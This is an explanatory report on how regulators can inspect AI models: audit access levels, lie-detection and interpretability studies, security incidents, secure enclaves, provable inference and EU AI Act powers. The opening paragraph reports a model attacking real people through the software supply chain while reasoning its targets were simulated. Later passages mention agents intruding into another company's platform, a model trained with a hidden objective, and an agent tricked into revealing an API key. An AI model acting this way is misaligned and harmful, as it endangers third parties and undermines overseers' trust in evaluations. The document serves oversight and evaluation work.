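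A model can also be wrong when it suspects that a situation is simulated. In July 2026, during one of AISI's own cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task through the software supply chain. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the evaluation in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A regulator should probably also be sceptical of a company that dismisses a bad test result because the model thought the test wasn't real.

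### The case for looking inside

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs lack information they need to check a developer's claims. With access to the weights and activations, an auditor can probe the model for weaknesses much more thoroughly, try to interpret its internal workings, and retrain it to see what it is capable of. With documents and data from the model's development, the auditor can also work out which tests are worth running. The argument was mainly about which methods each kind of access makes possible, and it left open how much those methods would improve an audit.

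In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams that didn't know the objective to find it. According to Goyal and colleagues, teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to black-box access failed. The result fits Casper's argument, but one team's failure is weak evidence. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison doesn't show which of them a regulator should ask for. If the training data mattered more, access to the weights alone might not help much.

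### How much access, and what can replace it

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues examined in finer detail how much an audit improves with access to the model, data (the number of queries the auditor can make) and computing power. They also asked whether an auditor who lacks one of these can make up for it with another.

A small neural network served as the auditor. The researchers trained it on examples with known answers, tested it on new ones, and used its size to measure computing. At the lowest level of access, it received only the audited model's output. The next level added the raw score behind the output or, for a language model, a summary of its word probabilities. Further levels added the activations in the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. The researchers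 applied the method to three tasks and ran every combination of access, data and computing 64 times.

| Auditor's question | Models audited | Queries | Size of the auditor's network | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters | Data and computing |
| Did the developer report the model's real response, or its response to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters | Access |
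| Is the language model's reply a lie? | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters | Access to one hidden layer |

The first task measures how much a classifier's average prediction differs between two groups of people, the kind of gap that a financial regulator would look for in lending. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as "approve" and "refuse". The gap is |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|, where f(x) is the model's prediction and A marks a person's group. A bigger auditing network cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided that the network was moderately large. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

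Access to internals helped mainly when the auditor had plenty of queries but a small network. With that many queries, more computing could replace access. An audit with 100 queries and a large network was already quite accurate from the outputs alone. This is because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the auditor can estimate it without access to internals, and the difficulty is getting enough outputs.

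In the second task, the auditor had to tell manipulated responses from honest ones. Its score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no outputs scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had, because a "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it.

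Averaged over all amounts of data and computing, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it still holds information about the input that later layers have lost. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mostly when the auditor had deeper access. In these tests, neither data nor computing could replace access. Goyal and colleagues add that a dishonest developer would find it harder to fake many layers of activations than to change one output, but that an auditor would need a capable network and many samples to detect the fakes.

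The third task used real language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with the same scoring as before. The auditor was trained on examples in which the model had been instructed either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model got wrong a statement that it otherwise answered correctly. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the auditor's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data partly made up for missing access. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without hidden layers but only 0.06 with them. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, the auditor scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. A network 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at the largest data size.

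Results differed between models in ways the averages don't show. From the reply text alone, the auditor scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral, and Mistral was the one model where more data could make up for the missing layers. A law that set the necessary level of access based on a study of one model could easily set the wrong level for another.

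A bigger problem appeared when Goyal and colleagues tested the trained auditors on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, two of the models gave scores slightly below 0.5. More transcripts tended to make the auditor worse at new lies, and deeper access also made it worse for some kinds, perhaps because the network had learned peculiarities of the lies it was trained on. A regulator that bought a lie detector because of the 0.99 score would be badly misled, since the model of a company under investigation is unlikely to tell the kind of lie the detector was trained on.

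The first two tasks used toy models with five inputs each, so their exact numbers won't carry over to a commercial chatbot, though the reasons behind them probably will. The study also didn't test access to weights or training data, which the Anthropic exercise gives some reason to value. Still, the results suggest that a general demand for "white-box access" is too crude. A regulator that wants to know whether the lender's chatbot treats two groups differently should ask for more queries and spend money on analysis. It needs internals, or another source for the same answers, to find out whether the lender has doctored the answers. This distinction also helps regulators negotiate, since a company that refuses to reveal activations for fear of losing trade secrets might agree to a few thousand more queries.

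### What internals cannot settle

A regulator that obtains the weights of a large model receives a file of billions of unlabeled numbers. Interpreting them requires tools that give a simplified description of how the model works.

A common kind of tool approximates a complicated model with a simple one, for example by reducing a credit model with hundreds of variables to a formula with a handful. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, point out that such a tool loses information by design, so the regulator has to choose what to keep. They show mathematically that a tool that preserves as much as possible about the model's average behaviour is generally the wrong choice. A regulator does better to target the fault it suspects. If it thinks a lender is understating the risk of its riskiest borrowers in order to lend more, it should ask what drives the model's errors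 for those borrowers. A tool that reports one thing can be enough to keep a lender honest if that is the only thing the lender can distort, but if there are more possible distortions than the tool can report, some may go undetected.

Blattner and colleagues' model also suggests that even a strong regulator may have reason to act late. It could allow only models simple enough to understand fully in advance, but simple models predict worse and adapt badly when conditions change. Blattner and colleagues find that in most settings it is better to permit complex models and audit them afterwards, as long as the distortion a lender would introduce is small compared with the uncertainty about the future. That condition is plausible for credit scoring, where a bad model costs money, but much harder to rely on where a single failure could be catastrophic.

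Auditors without access to a model's internals often train a second model to imitate it, then explain the imitation. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that different imitations can produce conflicting explanations, so a company can contest the one an auditor presents. The paper proposes a method that works directly from records of inputs and outputs, without an imitation or the hundreds or thousands of extra queries that standard tools need to explain each decision.

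But having the model itself doesn't remove the disagreement. Rawal and colleagues compared their method with SHAP, one of the two most widely used tools, on a model that predicts diabetes. For a 30-year-old patient, both ranked blood glucose as the most important factor, but the patient's age lowered the predicted risk according to their method and raised it according to SHAP. The results can differ because SHAP estimates how the prediction changes as the age changes, while the other method estimates how much knowing the age helps someone guess the prediction. In a discrimination case over a customer's age or postcode, each side could bring an expert with a respectable tool, and the court would first have to decide which of these measurements is legally relevant.

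Evidence from inside a model can also make a report seem better supported than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026), an AI model wrote 600 audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy, using different sets of evidence. It cited about four pieces of evidence per report when given the passages and notes on their content, and about ten when given readings from inside another language model. Human reviewers found the two sets of reports almost equally correct, but scored those with internal readings much lower for tying their claims to the text, at 3.25 against 4.52 on a scale from 1 to 5.

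Yoo then swapped in internal readings from the wrong case, and the auditor cited them almost as often as it had cited the right ones. In 39 of the 60 cases, reviewers rated the report as largely correct but also as seriously misusing its evidence. Only three of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. This was a hard test, because the auditor was a small AI model and internal readings add little to the analysis of a policy text. A specialist looking for a hidden objective should do better. The best results came from combining internal readings with the passages and notes. This made the reports slightly more useful than the passages and notes alone did, though misuse of evidence still rose. An agency that has just acquired access and has few specialists might well make the same mistake as Yoo's auditor, and a defence lawyer could use it to challenge the agency's findings.

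Even a perfect understanding of the model would leave many cases unresolved, because the breach may lie in how somebody used it. The EU's ban on social scoring, for example, concerns a purpose. A town council could use a general-purpose model to score its residents while a shop used the same model, with identical weights, to sort its email. The lender's breach might be one line in the system prompt or a staff decision to ignore complaints. An investigator who examined only the weights would miss both, but grey-box access and the lender's internal messages could reveal them fairly quickly.

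*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and fellow computer scientists and lawyers, makes the related argument that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. It may not be sufficient because code is hard to analyse, and code alone doesn't reveal how somebody ran it. Reading the program for a housing lottery, for example, won't show whether an official ran the draw once or repeated it until a favoured applicant won. Publishing the code may not be necessary because computer scientists have other ways to prove that a program followed a rule, some of which keep the program secret. The argument predates modern chatbots but applies more strongly to them, because much of the code that runs a large language model is generic. An investigator could read every line without learning what the chatbot tells people about loans.

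## Why companies resist access, and ways to inspect a model without taking it

AI companies can give several reasons for refusing a regulator access to model internals. A few apply to almost any outsider, but most apply only to an outsider who takes a copy away. Several arrangements avoid the objections to copying by letting outsiders examine a model that stays under the company's control.

### What companies say they would lose

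Companies usually resist access to protect their trade secrets. A rival that learned how a company chose its training data or designed its model could skip years of failed experiments, and no court can make it forget what it learned. Companies also have a legal reason to be strict, because the EU's directive on trade secrets protects information only if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that showed its training methods to every agency without conditions might weaken its claim to that protection.

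But telling a regulator is different from telling the public. European data protection officials have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave office, and courts can limit who reads a document or attends a hearing. Some risk remains, because an official who later joins a rival can keep every document secret and still remember which approaches failed. That risk is a good reason to send few people and collect only what is needed to answer the question, but not to refuse all inspection.

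Theft of the weights is a more serious worry. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and noted a growing number of statements that treat weight security as a national security issue. A thief can run the model without paying to train it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

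One defence against theft is to limit how much data can leave the servers, as Anthropic does, since weights are very large and text replies are small. But Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out that inference servers now produce around a terabyte of text a day. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 0.8 terabytes, so a thief who controlled all that output could in theory copy the model out in a day. A second copy on a regulator's network would need equally good defences, which few agencies have.

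Outside evaluators have already had security failures. METR (2026), the evaluation group whose review exposed the gap in Anthropic's transcript scan, disclosed two incidents on 31 August. In one, in March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine. A fault in an app the researcher had built with AI disabled the login without warning and left the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked an agent for its API key, the password that lets a program use a company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use models heavily.

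The stolen key worked only for public models, so it gave the attacker no more access than a paying customer has. The researcher had no access to unreleased models, models' hidden reasoning or companies' confidential information, and METR believes the attacker didn't reach any of these either.

The second incident caused less damage but was closer to what companies fear. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models were probing METR's public systems. At about the same time, a bug in a query tool exposed a database of unpublished evaluation data to anyone who found the bug. METR had meant the database to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it also held some sensitive data by accident. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered it.

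These incidents show that evaluators are targets and that even security-conscious ones make mistakes. They are much weaker evidence that outside access puts model weights at risk, because the attackers were after keys and data. The obvious precautions are spending limits, short-lived keys and separate storage for sensitive results. METR has since added spending alerts where it could and shortened the life of its credentials.

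Companies also cite their users' privacy. Chat logs do contain private information, but many audits don't need them because the testers write their own prompts. When an audit does need user data, the regulator can sometimes analyse it without collecting it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 pilot in which outside researchers studied the French video platform Dailymotion's private records of which videos it had shown. They used software from OpenMined, an organisation that builds tools for this kind of analysis.

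Companies also fear that an outsider could copy a model without access to its weights, by asking it many questions and training a second model on the answers. Access to the model's hidden reasoning and output probabilities makes each answer more useful for this. *Claude Advanced a Century-Old Math Bound* (highlearningrate newsletter, 2026) describes research from August in which people fed encrypted blocks of a model's reasoning to weaker models of the same family and recovered the hidden text.

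But that attack went through commercial interfaces, so customers pose the risk as much as auditors do. Goyal and colleagues' largest lie-detection audit used 3,000 transcripts per model, which a busy business customer could generate in a day. An auditor also works under its own name and can sign an agreement not to train on the answers. The objection is stronger when the auditor wants hidden reasoning or activations, which customers don't get.

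Finally, access takes up the time of skilled staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for their substantial effort on a process with no established template. Anthropic has described daily contact with American and British government testers during critical phases of their work. Dozens of regulators, each with its own method, would multiply the burden. The largest developers could handle even that, but a company with thirty employees might not be able to, so regulators would have to share results or reserve the most demanding inspections for the most powerful models.

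### How the law weighs secrecy against inspection

The EU's highest court has ruled on the secrecy objection in a case similar to the lender's. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment was made, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold the rest. The score it disclosed even suggested that her credit was very good.

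In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The agency didn't have to give her the full algorithm, and sending her a complex formula wouldn't have met its duty because she couldn't have understood it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

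If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer sees. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied customers access when it would compromise a trade secret.

This is a strong answer to the trade secret objection, but it has limits. The right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A chatbot that refuses a loan would probably qualify, while one that only suggests an expensive loan might not. The procedure also starts only after someone has received a bad decision. This case was slow, too. In October 2019, more than five years before the ruling, an Austrian court had found that the agency broke the law, and after the ruling the case still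 had to return to Vienna.

The USMCA, a trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, took effect in 2020. Article 19.16 forbids each country to demand source code, or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software that belongs to someone from another member country. A regulator or court may still require a company to preserve the code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

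That exception makes late access legally safer than early access. A regulator that suspects a particular product can ask for its code, whereas a law requiring every foreign company to submit code before it sells anything could breach the agreement. The words "inspection" and "examination" might cover some routine checks, if each concerns a specific product. The clause also doesn't mention model weights. Engineers write source code, while training produces weights, so a government could argue that the ban doesn't apply to weights. The United States itself withdrew support for similar rules in World Trade Organization talks in 2023, to leave room to regulate technology companies.

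In the United States, companies can also invoke the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant to enter the private areas of a business without its consent. A judge can issue the warrant under a neutral inspection plan, even if the inspectors don't suspect that business of a violation. Closely regulated industries don't get this protection, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court counted only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. AI development is unlikely to join them unless Congress first regulates it much more heavily.

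Demands for documents are easier to justify. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency can demand information just to check that a company is obeying the law, as long as it has authority over the subject and the demand is relevant and not too vague. The company must have a chance to challenge the demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. Corporations have no right against self-incrimination, so the company can't refuse on that ground.

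Two other parts of the Constitution mainly restrict what the government does with the information it obtains. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property, so an agency that promises to keep them secret and then discloses them may owe compensation. The First Amendment limits laws that force companies to speak. In 2024, a federal appeals court relied on it to block parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and other contested content. Companies had to take positions on controversial matters in those reports, so the case is a poor precedent for refusing to give an inspector a confidential technical file.

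American constitutional law therefore allows a lot of early inspection. When an agency can't demand a model's test results, it is usually because no legislature has given it the power to do so.

### Access that the company hosts

The simplest compromise is a research interface, an expanded version of the one business customers use. Evaluators send in prompts or small programs and may receive output probabilities, hidden reasoning or activations along with ordinary answers. They may also be able to test unreleased models or versions without safeguards. METR lists access keys for hidden reasoning, non-public models and models without safeguards among the credentials it has to protect.

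This kind of access already works for the largest models. In June 2026, for example, METR published its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator can work from its own office and run thousands of tests overnight while the weights stay on the company's servers.

However, the evaluator has to trust that the company has connected it to the right model and isn't altering the results. The company may also see all the test questions and could train its next model to pass them. The interface may not support the method the evaluator needs, such as retraining the model to find out what it could do. And a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as an ongoing voluntary collaboration.

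Investigators can see more by working under supervision on company premises. They use the company's computers and leave with notes that the company has cleared. They can read code, logs and internal messages that they would not get through an interface, and ask the engineers what a strange entry means. Nobody has to send anything sensitive over the internet.

METR worked this way at OpenAI for six days in the summer of 2026, unpaid, to investigate an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into another company's platform, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. This was about as realistic as a pilot can be, because it concerned a real incident at a leading developer. But it was short enough that one person reading for eight hours a day would have had about two and a half seconds for each of the more than 70,000 messages the agents had exchanged.

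Visiting inspectors mostly see what the company shows them. They may not know that a relevant database exists, and a company that chooses which staff they meet can steer them without lying. Distance also limits visits, since data protection officials in Vienna could not realistically fly to San Francisco for every complaint about a chatbot.

An embedded evaluator can overcome some of this. With a desk, an account and several weeks, an evaluator can learn which systems exist and notice when an official description doesn't match what the staff do. One METR employee, who had no stake in the system's success, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The company learned about weaknesses in the system from this work, and the employee published the results in March 2026.

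Much depends here on the evaluator's independence. People who work beside a team for weeks may come to share its assumptions, and an organisation that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR showed its report on the two security incidents to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes after their feedback. Checks like this catch errors and protect secrets, but the company being examined shouldn't decide what the public reads. METR said that the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report* had allowed it more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations, and it wants such assessments to become regular across the industry. But unlike the resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, METR can't compel a company to show it files.

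### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is protected hardware in which agreed code can run on secret data without either party seeing the other's secrets. Suppose the lender's regulator has written a set of test questions that it doesn't want the AI company to see, and the company doesn't want the regulator to see the weights. They could proceed as follows:

1. Both parties read and approve a program that will put the questions to the model and calculate a score.
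2. The chip loads the program into a sealed part of its memory and issues a signed fingerprint of what it has loaded. This step is called attestation.
3. Each party checks the fingerprint. If it matches the approved program, the company sends the encrypted weights and the regulator sends the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the results that both parties agreed to release.

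The regulator learns the score, and perhaps a few breakdowns of it, without trusting the company's staff to report it honestly. The company can't train its model on the questions because it has never seen them. A model trained on a test's questions may pass the test without being any safer.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how OpenMined tried this with the UK institute and Anthropic. They used Nvidia's H100 chip and a biology dataset that the institute hosted. Anthropic supplied an openly available model as a stand-in for its own, so no valuable weights were at risk. The experiment showed that the software worked, but it did not show whether a company would trust it.

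Google DeepMind later took that step. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports on pilots that used secret questions from Singapore's AI safety institute and MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. The pilots were "double-blind" in that the evaluators couldn't see the model and the developer couldn't see the questions. This is much stronger evidence than the earlier test because both sides had secrets at risk. The American standards agency NIST has also agreed to work with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners.

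Getting this far took years of work and funding. According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*, one funder recommended a grant of $10.9 million over two years for this work alone. Once the software exists, each further evaluation should cost much less.

Everyone involved still has to trust the chip's maker, whose keys sign the fingerprint, and the approved program, which might leak secrets through the results it releases. Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to attack it in ways the fingerprint doesn't reveal, and the company under inspection has that access if the machine is in its own data centre.

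Enclaves suit fixed tests better than open-ended investigations. A team searching for a model's hidden objective changes its methods several times a day, and each change would need the company's approval. Approving standard tools in advance would help, but investigators would still be limited to those tools. An enclave also doesn't prove that the model inside it is the one customers use.

### Proving that customers get the audited model

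Cryptography offers a way to make that connection. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint: changing even one weight would produce a different string. The regulator audits the model with that fingerprint, for instance in an enclave. Later, when the deployed service answers a customer, the company produces a proof that

y = F(W, x, r)

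where W is the committed weights, x the prompt, r the random seed used to choose words, y the answer, and F the exact calculation that the model performs. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the regulator can check this without learning anything else about W. It then knows that the answer came from the model it audited and not, say, from a cheaper one that the company substituted. Nobody needs to trust the company, the chip or the building, only the cryptography and the software that implements it.

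Until recently, such proofs were practical only for small models. In 2025, Qu, Sun and colleagues produced a proof for GPT-2, a model from 2019, in about 22 seconds (*zkGPT*). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, which works on a model thousands of times larger. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* described a rival system and compared the two with earlier work. The table gives some of those results. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one.

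| System | Model | Text covered by one run | Time to prove | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| zkGPT, by Qu and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Not stated | 22 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve, by Anthropic and others | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, about 16 billion of them used per token | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds | Yes |
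| Sable, by Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the times aren't directly comparable. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply. An optional setting checks all of them, but against a looser standard, and a reply that the company cut short would still pass. Sable checks the whole reply, including where it stops and how the model chose each word, but each proof reveals a little about the weights. After about 20,000 proofs, a verifier could work out a secret model completely. For now, Solberg recommends Sable for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

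Both systems are still far too slow to prove every answer. With Sable, producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. But a regulator doesn't need to check every answer. If a company secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 randomly chosen checks would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, those checks would cost about $19.

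For the spot check to work, the company must commit to each answer before it learns which ones the regulator will pick. Otherwise it could use the audited model only for the answers it knew would be checked. It must also keep the prompts and seeds long enough to produce the proofs.

The arithmetic is a bigger practical obstacle. Companies normally run models with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can change slightly with the hardware or the number of requests the server handles at once. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, so there is no single correct calculation to prove. FlashProve and Sable solve this by converting the model to whole numbers, but the converted model doesn't quite match the original. Its most likely next token differed from the original's in about 14% of positions with Sable, and in 7% to 9% with FlashProve on two sets of text. On MMLU, a broad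 test of knowledge, the converted Qwen2.5 scored 81.8% and the original 83.2%.

A company would therefore have to serve its customers the same converted model it gives the auditor. If it served them the ordinary model, the proofs about the converted one would describe a model they were not using.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by proving answers from a model that runs normally, but most of the evidence comes from small models. A proof for a 0.6-billion-weight model took 450 seconds. A much faster test on a 30-billion-weight model covered only one part of the calculation and treated the weights involved as public.

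Faster methods give less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the company commits to all the intermediate numbers of a calculation, then reveals a few for checking. On a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But each check covers only a small part of the calculation and reveals some of the weights. That trade-off may be acceptable when the checker is a regulator with a duty of secrecy, but not when it is a customer who might be a competitor.

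Similar proofs might one day settle claims about how a company trained its model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested models with up to 13 billion weights, and proving the parts of the work it covered took 131 seconds for a 512-token passage. Large training runs process trillions of tokens, so proving an entire run this way is infeasible, and a regulator would have to rely on samples.

None of these proofs shows that an answer was lawful, because the audit may have missed a fault or the fault may lie in the system prompt. Song wants to cover hidden prompts as well, without revealing them, which would be useful when a provider adds secret instructions.

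## What the law lets regulators demand

Most outside examinations of frontier models so far have happened with the company's consent. If the company refuses, a regulator needs legal powers, which usually let it demand answers first, then access, and then changes to the product or its withdrawal. The regulator has to show more at each step. If a law requires suspicion at an early step, enforcement will come late, however good the inspection tools are.

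### The EU's steps for a general-purpose model

Under the EU AI Act, national authorities enforce the rules on most AI systems, while the European Commission alone, acting through its AI Office, enforces those on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Companies can build these models, like the one behind the lender's chatbot, into many different products. In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) gave the Office new powers over AI systems but did not change the enforcement steps for models.

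| Step | What must come first | What the Commission can get |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | A willing company | Explanations of its testing and safeguards |
| Request for information (Article 91) | A stated purpose connected with compliance | Documents and answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Consultation of a board of national representatives, and either insufficient answers under Article 91 or a systemic risk to investigate | Access to the model |
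| Corrective measures (Article 93) | A need for them and, for orders to reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation that raised serious concern | Changes to the model, limits on its sale, withdrawal or recall |
| Fine (Article 101) | Preliminary findings and at least 21 days for the company to reply | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can send a request under Article 91 without suspecting a breach. It can ask for the technical documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, or for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It may hold a dialogue with the provider before sending the request, but it does not have to.

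Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the most powerful models to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. An alert is therefore the expected trigger, but not a required one. On paper, the AI Office could examine a frontier model without suspecting its provider of anything or requesting documents first. With a less powerful model, it has to ask for information first and find the answers insufficient.

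The Act mentions only two ways to access a model, interfaces and source code. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out detailed rules that go much further. The Commission may demand the weights, access to the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. It may also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The regulation doesn't mention training data, but its list of what the Commission may request is not exhaustive.

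The Commission can also order the provider to switch off any logging of what the Commission's evaluators do, which helps keep the test questions secret from the provider. Staff-level access to the hosting infrastructure should make it much easier to spot whether the provider has substituted another model.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a provider's model. It must consider whether they have had contracts with that provider or any other over at least the previous twelve months. This is a sensible test of independence, but it counts against many of the most experienced evaluators, because people have so far usually learned to evaluate frontier models by working with the companies that made them.

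The rules also provide for companies to send information in real time or close to it, with the Commission setting the method and duration. This is the closest the EU's AI law comes to continuous supervision of a model. The Commission would presumably still have to show that it needs the information under Article 91, which would be harder for a permanent feed than for a temporary one.

Under Article 93, an order to reduce a systemic risk requires an evaluation that gave rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the harsher order to withdraw a model requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A company that received a withdrawal order without a prior evaluation would surely argue in court that nobody had shown it to be necessary.

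The Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It must also find that, at first sight, the provider has broken the Act, so it can't use this power against a model that is dangerous but appears to comply.

The Commission has plenty of time for slower cases, because it can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

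### Who can examine the lender's chatbot

Regulators have different powers over AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. The Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The lender's chatbot would probably count as high-risk if it decided who gets a loan, but perhaps not if it only suggested products.

For a high-risk system that a lender uses in its financial services, Article 74 normally gives the job to the lender's financial supervisor. The provider of the system has to give the supervisor full access to the documentation and to the data used for training and testing, as far as the supervisor needs them. Source code comes last. The supervisor has to make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

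- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- It has exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or they have proved insufficient.

This order makes technical sense, but it gives a reluctant company an argument for delay, because the supervisor could nearly always have tried one more test. Article 74 doesn't mention weights. A supervisor might argue that they count as part of the documentation or the code, and a provider would no doubt argue that they don't.

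Supervisors can test the system itself more easily. The EU's general law on product checks lets officials make unannounced inspections and acquire samples under a cover identity, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do both remotely. An official could therefore pose as a customer and send the chatbot the several thousand loan enquiries needed to detect unequal treatment.

Regulators can't yet use any of these powers to check a lending system against the high-risk rules, because the Digital Omnibus postponed those rules to 2 December 2027.

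Under Article 75, as amended by the same law, the AI Office alone supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. For these systems, the new Article 75a lets officials enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company obstructs them and a judge's permission where national law requires it. They can also order a company to explain its system and to keep data that it might otherwise delete, such as logs kept for only a few weeks.

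The Office may use these powers on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it starts a formal investigation, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The main limit is that the right of entry covers only premises in the Union, so officials could visit a provider's office in Dublin but not its engineers and servers in California.

The AI Office doesn't oversee the lender's chatbot, because the lender built it on another company's model. The financial supervisor can examine the chatbot but must leave the model to the AI Office. Under the Act, if a supervisor can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave the Office 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

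### The first use of the powers

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most providers of the most advanced models signed a voluntary code of practice during that year explaining how to comply.

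Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The first formal requests date from 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Each request was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of the most powerful models received additional questions about systemic risk.

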